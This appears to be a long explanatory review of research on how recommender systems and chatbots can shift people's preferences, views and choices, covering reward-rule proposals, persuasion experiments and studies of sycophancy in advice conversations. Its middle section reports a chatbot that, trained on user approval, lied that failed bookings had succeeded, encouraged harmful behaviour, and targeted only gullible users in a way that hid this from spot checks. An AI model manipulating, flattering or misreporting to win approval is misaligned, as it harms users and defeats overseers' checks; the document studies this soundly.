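Influence scores higher than doing nothing when −100 + 100(*H* − 1) is greater than 10*H*, or *H* is greater than about 2.2. If doing nothing were worth 0 per step instead of 10, the two strategies would tie at two steps, and influence would still score higher from three steps on.

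Natural Bob objects to the theories even for times when he would have come to enjoy them. But his objection counts only once, because influenced Bob gives the scores after the first step. A stronger objection would only delay the result. If natural Bob scored the theories at −1,000, influence would still have the higher total score from the thirteenth step.

Concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale, so that one's gains can make up for the other's losses. Carroll and colleagues give a case that makes this assumption hard to accept. A woman in her ordinary state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she scores everything 20 points higher, perhaps because she is elated, so she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. In both states she would rather be left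 alone. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system maximising real-time reward would therefore influence her, even though she opposes it in both states.

The paper also proves a general theorem about simple cases. Suppose there are finitely many states, nothing is random, and the person has two cognitive states, with an action that moves her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step by changing her than by never changing her, and the horizon is long enough, then every strategy that maximises real-time reward will change her. This is because any reward lost by changing her is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every step. The theorem is about the best strategy, which a real training run may not find.

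### Whose preferences should count?

One obvious fix is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system will then leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, its best strategy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifted away from them by chance, its best strategy would be to bring him back, whatever he wanted by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may ask to stay one. Unlike Bob, Parfit's young nobleman chose this kind of lock-in, which he wanted his wife to enforce, and he may have had good reasons.

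The preferences a system locks in may be for means rather than ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A man may give high scores to reminders to go running because he thinks running is good for his back. A system that treated running as an end in itself would keep reminding him to run even after he had learned that it was making his back worse.

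Scoring by initial preferences can also drive people away from those preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises the score based on his initial preferences will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

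Developers could instead shorten the horizon. Influencing Bob doesn't increase total reward within two steps, and a system with a two-step horizon can't learn influence that takes ten steps. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less, so she clicks less next week. A system that counts only the next click will keep choosing such headlines, because the later loss never enters its training. A longer horizon can correct this, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying one. However, a longer horizon could also reward other strategies, such as encouraging compulsive use of the site.

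It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. Each choice looks like a one-step decision, but the length of a session depends partly on what the system shows later. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are good enough, it will eventually learn the same strategy as a long-horizon system. They add that real systems are messier, for instance because companies filter and reorder the results to add variety.

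The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. In the table, a "version" of a person means the person in one of her possible cognitive states.

| Rule | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | It pays to move her into a state that gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end, judging everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
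| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock her in, or push her into a life she comes to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and would still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but her cognitive states must develop as they would have without the system | Often the system may do little or nothing |
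| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | It allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | One objecting version can block everything except doing nothing |

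Ordinary chatbot training resembles final reward in that raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Carroll and colleagues proposed their own rule, ParetoUD. It considers only policies that no version of the person thinks are worse than inaction, and picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. But natural Bob would veto the conspiracy theories, so the system would do nothing. That seems right for Bob, but the same rule would forbid much teaching and therapy, where people often object at first to things they are later glad of.

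Several of these rules compare the system with doing nothing, which is hard to define for a feed.

### Why the numbers can't show which influence is legitimate

The second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will leave her energised, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be too tired to want it.

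Many people would think the trainer might be right to nudge Diana, but few would say the same about turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If both judgements are correct, any rule that uses only the numbers must get at least one case wrong. Designers could write a separate rule for each case, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, holidays and politics at once, and nobody can write a rule for every influence in advance.

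One could object that the model leaves out much of what distinguishes Ruth from Leila. A fuller version might record whether the influence gave the person reasons, whether she knew about it, and whether she had asked for it. The current model has no direct way to represent a wish to be changed. Carroll and colleagues accept this and suggest that future versions could let people score the changes in themselves as well as the system's actions.

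That would help but wouldn't remove the problem, because Bob might approve of his conversion once it had happened. The designers would again have to decide whether to believe what he said before it or after it. They would need a view about legitimate influence before they could choose the facts that matter, and Frankfurt, Christman and Wolf would each give them a different one.

### Simulated viewers

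Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether training would find such strategies in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated viewers whose preferences were directions on a circle. A viewer engaged most with items that pointed the same way as her preferences, and those preferences drifted towards whatever she expected the system to keep offering. All viewers' preferences started near 130 degrees. Viewers with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so shifting preferences to either place could raise engagement.

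One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next step. A second used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps. A third also used reinforcement learning, but its training rewarded choices that would suit both people's starting preferences and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random items |
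|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one that counted only the next step, and it drove most viewers into one small region of the circle. What they watched there had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The next-step recommender pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the extra terms made the long-horizon recommender serve people's original preferences far better but reduced its engagement by about 30%, which helps explain why a company might not add them.

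So ordinary training can find the strategy Russell described when that strategy is rewarded. The experiment is much weaker evidence about real feeds, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate people. They also took their rule for how preferences change from economic theory, and real people's preferences may change more slowly or in other ways.

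### Chatbots trained on approval

Two years later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described a similar experiment with language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They repeatedly retrained it to give more of the replies that earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users.

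Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings. It encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and agreed with political views however extreme they were. When users weren't sure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. In the fourth setting, its ticket-booking tool always failed, and it often told users that the booking had gone through.

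Sometimes, after a booking failed, the chatbot instead suggested that the user might not want the trip, for example by asking whether she was sure about New York in this weather. Elster's fox decided for himself that the grapes were sour, but here the chatbot had learned to talk people out of wanting what it could not get them, because that earned better ratings than admitting the failure.

In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice, and it still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

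The usual precautions worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies with more of the subtle discouragement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to identify the manipulative models. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

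These results are closer to clickbait than to the slow conversion of Bob. The training used a horizon of only one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not get much worse. The chatbot mostly learned to flatter or lie, which can earn approval without changing what anyone wants. The advice setting comes closer to changing what users want, but there the researchers stipulated that users would enjoy the harmful choice, which they admit is unrealistic.

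No real users took part either. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which real people did the rating. In that study, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. This supports the general worry about approval, though it concerns beliefs rather than wants.

### Has a deployed system done this?

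Companies train some of their products in ways that could create incentives to influence users. YouTube and Meta have published work on recommender systems that use reinforcement learning, and some chatbot companies retrain their models on user feedback.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This supports the prediction that a system trained on approval may learn to win it in ways its makers don't want. But OpenAI did not show that the update had changed what users wanted.

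To show that a deployed system had done what Russell described, researchers would have to establish that people's wants changed, that the change raised the system's reward, and that training favoured the system's behaviour for that reason. The simulations do not show this in a deployed system, and the field experiments on feeds address only the first point and found no clear lasting change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. In a 2024 paper, they still treated it as an open question whether real recommender systems had learned harmful long-term strategies.

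## How far can an AI change people's choices and views by talking to them?

A feed influences people mostly through what it shows them. A chatbot can also give reasons, answer objections and, if its owner wants, hide what it is arguing for. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned bad behavior from the ratings of simulated users. Other researchers have deliberately given a chatbot something to argue for and measured how much it changed real people's choices or views. These experiments show what a company could do, but they aren't evidence that any company is doing it. In one experiment, the chatbot nearly tripled how often people picked certain products. In another, it slipped arguments into people's conversations for eight weeks and hardly changed their views.

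### Choosing a book, a gadget or a fund

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to browse a catalogue of about 5,500 titles and pick one to receive. They had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

In one experiment, some people chose books from an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first, and 22.4% of them picked a sponsored one. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% chose a sponsored one, which was not significantly more than with search. When it was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The five models were about equally persuasive.

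The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot disparaged the other books, either by attaching warnings to them or by giving them a single flat sentence. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics. The chatbots rarely invented facts, so a reader who checked their statements for falsehoods would have missed most of what they were doing.

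*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether an AI adviser could move people to options that were clearly worse. The 233 participants imagined themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unreviewed gadget available only for pre-order, or blaming oneself for the quarrel. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated them again. The model had instructions to help some participants and a hidden aim of steering others towards a particular harmful option.

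In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the adviser that had a hidden aim and 13% with the helpful one. In the shopping situations the figures were 61% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28%. Giving the model a list of established manipulation tactics didn't make people switch more often. The helpful adviser moved people to the best purchase in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the adviser with a hidden aim.

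Those purchases were imaginary, but in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) paid people according to their choices. Participants invested a fixed sum in each period through one of two funds that tracked the same virtual index. One fund charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share at the end. For any given sum, one fund pays more whatever the market does, although the fees look like a trade-off. Suppose a woman invests £100 a period. The first fund takes £2 of each payment and 5% at the end, while the second takes £6 and 2%. She keeps £93.10 of each payment with the first (£98 × 0.95) and £92.12 with the second (£94 × 0.98), before any change in the index, which affects both equally. If she invested £200 a period, the second fund would be better.

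A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with people who got no advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Human advisers earning a commission also shifted choices in both directions, but by less. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it.

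### Labels and noticing

The obvious remedy, telling people that the adviser has an interest, did not clearly reduce its influence in two experiments. In one version of the eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on those books. 55.5% of participants chose one, not significantly below the 61.2% who did so without a label. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in their decision, and it influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

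One likely reason is that a label shows which book is sponsored, but not that the faint praise for its rivals was part of the sales pitch. The labelled chatbot was fairly open about its aim, so its influence can't have depended on hiding it.

Without a label, only 22% of people whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was told to conceal its aim, 15% noticed, but it also persuaded fewer people. 40.7% chose a sponsored book, still nearly twice the figure for search. In Sabour and colleagues' study, most of the participants whom GPT-4o was steering called it helpful. The researchers didn't ask them directly whether it had an ulterior motive, so more people may have suspected one than the few who mentioned it.

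After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it, and persuaded participants were as likely to keep theirs as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or about a seventh.

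Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had merely given in would presumably have taken the dollar. But two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, so most of them can't have wanted the book they chose very much, whether or not a chatbot had talked them into it.

### Arguing about policy and asking for money

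*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for around 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

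The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions they thought easiest to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for untrained members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and about 14 for the AI systems. Many debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then moved people by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

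The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Although it is usually sensible to be persuaded by reasons, people can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

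In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Earlier research had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, so an AI that was good at changing opinions might not have been good at raising money.

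### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to talk about the choice or view the AI was meant to influence, whereas in daily life people talk to chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working assistant, with web search and a phone app, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation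 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

When an AI argued covertly over eight weeks, people's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, views shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation.

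Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 SD, and slightly less inclined to keep using it. Cruder attempts are much easier to spot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok made the news when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is harder than many people fear. This seems right for what they tested, a restrained paragraph on one political subject added to the assistant's instructions. But a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or choose the sources it relies on, and it could keep trying to persuade people for years.

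### How long the effects last

The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the main experiment, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. They had earlier tested the platform on another subject, paying users to discuss with the assistant whether social media is good for mental health. They told the assistant to argue to some users that it is, and to give others both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues also went back to their participants months after the conversations.

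| What people reported or gave | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Views on British policy, after talking to an AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Views on British policy, after talking to a human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after five to ten months, not significant |
| Gift to Save the Children, after talking to an AI | 21.3 pence | No detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months |
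| Views on social media, after talking to an AI | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks; 0.03 SD after nine, not significant |

So most of the effect of one conversation disappears within months, although the AI's effect on policy views lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. Nobody knows what repeated conversations would do. They might restore the effect as it fades or increase it, and people might also learn to discount what they hear.

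### Why the effects differ so much

The open conversation about basic income had an effect of 21 percentage points, the chatbot advising on funds 24 to 29, and the bookselling chatbot 39 when compared with search. These figures measure different things but are broadly similar in size. Only the covert argument had a very different effect, so the main question is what it lacked.

Low exposure explains much of the shortfall. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and never raised it with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. After five weeks only a third had heard about it from the assistant, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. But low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD among people who received at least one argument for the assigned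 side, and people whose habits gave the assistant more openings moved no further than the rest. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing also explains some of the gap, because people took the survey minutes after the open conversation but might take it weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to make such a remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. People ended up in this group because of what they chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the decay in the table.

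How far a chatbot can sway someone also depends on whether they are already making a choice. Someone shopping for a novel has asked for suggestions, has no favourite among 5,500 titles and has to pick something, so the chatbot only needs to influence a choice they are about to make. Someone who asks for help with a household budget, however, has not asked what the government should do about poverty. Shopping assistants have many chances to influence a choice, but Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026 in which only about one in 10,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude included a request for a voting recommendation.

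Prior opinion seems to protect people less than one might expect. Among those who began by opposing a British policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. The open chatbot in the American experiment always argued against the user's existing view and still had a large effect. But few people hold fixed views on basic income, which is partly why the researchers picked it. The debaters had also chosen British policies they could argue for well. The AIs and the debaters might all have been less persuasive on abortion, where more people have fixed views.

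The stakes were low throughout, so they explain little of the difference between the experiments. Participants risked a free book, small experimental payments, part of a £1 bonus or nothing. People choosing a mortgage may well be harder to sway, but they may also be more likely to ask for advice.

### What a purchase, a view or a gift shows about wants

The chatbot that promoted the worse fund changed what people did, apparently without changing what they wanted. Presumably they wanted more money both before and after the conversation, but came to believe something false about how to get it. The same explanation works for the books, as it did for the films that MovieLens recommended. Sabour and colleagues specified the needs and the budget in their shopping scenarios, so participants had hardly any room to revise them.

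A change in someone's view of a policy is harder to interpret because, as with X's feeds, it may reflect new beliefs rather than new wants. In the side test on social media, the conversations seem to have changed what people believed more than what they wanted done. The persuading assistant made people less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people, or that scientists consider social media harmful, but it had no detectable effect on whether they wanted to ban under-sixteens from using social media.

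A donation costs the giver money, so it is better evidence of what someone wants than a rating is. But the AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, and its listeners may always have cared about children and only learned that 50 pence could help one. If the AI had made them more generous people, one might have expected them to give more when they received another pound four and a half months later, but they didn't.

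That second offer gave everyone the same choice long after the influence had stopped. Most of the experiments on feeds lacked a similar test of whether people's wants had changed. The result is evidence against a lasting change from one ten-minute conversation. None of these results shows whether people came to care more or less about reading, money, fairness or charity for their own sake.

### Judgements and values

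Two experiments come closer to testing whether AI can change people's goals. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a person had rated high and for strictness about acts they had rated low. The low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

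The experiment was small, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out this drift as the explanation. The "moral values" in the paper's title are judgements of particular cases, and someone can decide that the manager had a decent excuse without caring any less about fairness. The chatbot also had no consistent lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

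Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly, with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas in sequence. For each, the participants wrote advice to the person facing it and then reported their own values. Before advising on the second, most talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The rest read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had written.

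People who talked to the chatbots moved towards values that serve their own interests and away from values that concern other people, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade them. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations across the three models, and came mainly from people giving more weight to values such as achievement and power. It had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which people considered without an AI.

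Such a brief change probably reflects which values were most on people's minds at the time rather than what they care about over the years, and Rahman and colleagues describe it similarly. They also cite evidence that values can change for longer. A 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, with no AI involved, still had a detectable effect four weeks later. None of these experiments had a chatbot try to change people's values and then followed those people for months.

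A temporary shift in values could still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. Rahman and colleagues imagine a person asking a chatbot about a better-paid job in another city when their partner would rather stay. If the conversation makes career seem more important for an hour, and the person accepts the job during it, they may have to live with the decision long after their values have returned to normal.

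## What happens when people ask AI assistants how to live?

People also ask chatbots what they should do without anyone trying to steer them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% asked for personal guidance. Three-quarters of those were about health, work, relationships or money. Many of these questions are presumably about how to reach a goal the person already has, such as lowering their blood pressure. But someone who asks "should I leave her?" may be asking the assistant to judge what matters as well as how to get it.

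### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. It defines values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, which makes them close to ends.

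Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might push her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first. Or she might have it draft her public comment because she is short of time, and the comment might misstate her position.

Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. A doctor has similar potential to disempower a patient, because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness, but whether she does so depends on how she uses that control.

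| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or leaves a misperception unchallenged | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Delegated value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Delegated actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

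A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts moderate and severe as a match.

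The model rated about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The model found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

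Claude mostly agreed with the distorted beliefs users already held and rarely invented new ones. For instance, it told people who believed they were under surveillance that ordinary coincidences proved it. In the second group, users asked who was in the right or whether a partner was toxic, and Claude gave a verdict. In the third, it wrote complete messages to lovers and relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Users usually asked for these responses and rarely objected to them.

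They also seem to have liked it. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, conversations with moderate or severe potential of each kind got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, which adds to the worry about training systems on approval. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated more careful replies. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer.

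### Why changed values would go unnoticed

The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages written by Claude and said afterwards "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual cases of distorted value judgements among the 1.5 million conversations.

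That is very weak evidence that there were none. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Suppose a woman asks whether to forgive her brother, accepts Claude's verdict that he doesn't deserve it, and years later feels that this was never really her view. She is unlikely to return to that conversation and say so. If her values had changed completely, she would have no regret, just as Leila would have no complaint about a flawless feed.

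The separate set of rated conversations did include some distorted value judgements, and users gave them unusually low ratings. But regret is one of the main signs used by the model to detect these cases, so it picks out the people who noticed and minded. To find the others, researchers would have to ask people what they value before they consult an assistant, ask them again later, and compare them with people who had not consulted one.

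### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

Transcripts also seldom show what people do next. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their own health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that many people will report following almost any friendly suggestion. When the advice was high-stakes, over 60% said they had followed it.

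Getting advice on a personal problem did not make people feel better than talking about hobbies did. Their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's just after the conversation, and no different by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did feel better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely to improve anyway. The advice may still have been good, because someone who gets a lump examined may be no happier three weeks later.

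These people reported their own behaviour, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. On average, those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT chose to give £25.80, those who discussed it with another participant chose £28.30, and those who discussed it with nobody chose £30.40. The differences were not statistically significant, but people found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

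One explanation is that the chatbot adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all twenty attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

So some of the people who told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed the advice may have been doing roughly what they already had in mind. However, people in that study were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, though this is only a correlation. The two experiments also asked about different things, and a person may have a fair idea of how much she wants to give to charity but very little idea of how to talk to her manager.

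### Advice that agrees with the person asking

In the donation experiment, the chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post used, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

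Maier and colleagues object that people on Reddit are unusually argumentative, which makes them a poor standard for ordinary human advice. The objection is fair, though their own experiment found a large gap between the chatbot and human advisers given the same task. The objection also matters less for Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, which compared one AI with another.

In one of these, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person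 less often, which may partly explain these differences.

A person could keep the same goals after such a conversation but act against them. Suppose a woman who cares about being a loyal friend skips a friend's exhibition, and a chatbot tells her she was right to put herself first. She may value loyalty as much as before but believe she has nothing to apologise for. After many such conversations, she might also come to think loyalty requires less of her. The experiment couldn't show that change because it covered a single conversation and measured what people intended to do.

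Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, but in 25% of those on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality. Claude was sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18% of conversations) than when they didn't (9%). Anthropic trained newer models partly on examples of this problem, and says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as its predecessor. Claude models did the grading. Anthropic adds that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would otherwise have asked.

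### Turning to AI first

Getting advice from an AI can also change where people go for advice next time. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the study, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

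| Conversations during the month | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused much of the difference. Familiarity with ChatGPT alone would have affected the third group too. But the researchers only surveyed people and did not observe whom they actually turned to. Most people in every group said they would still choose a human.

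In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar over a shorter period. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and people became more receptive to its advice over that time. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot had a profile drawn from a survey they had filled in, did not. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

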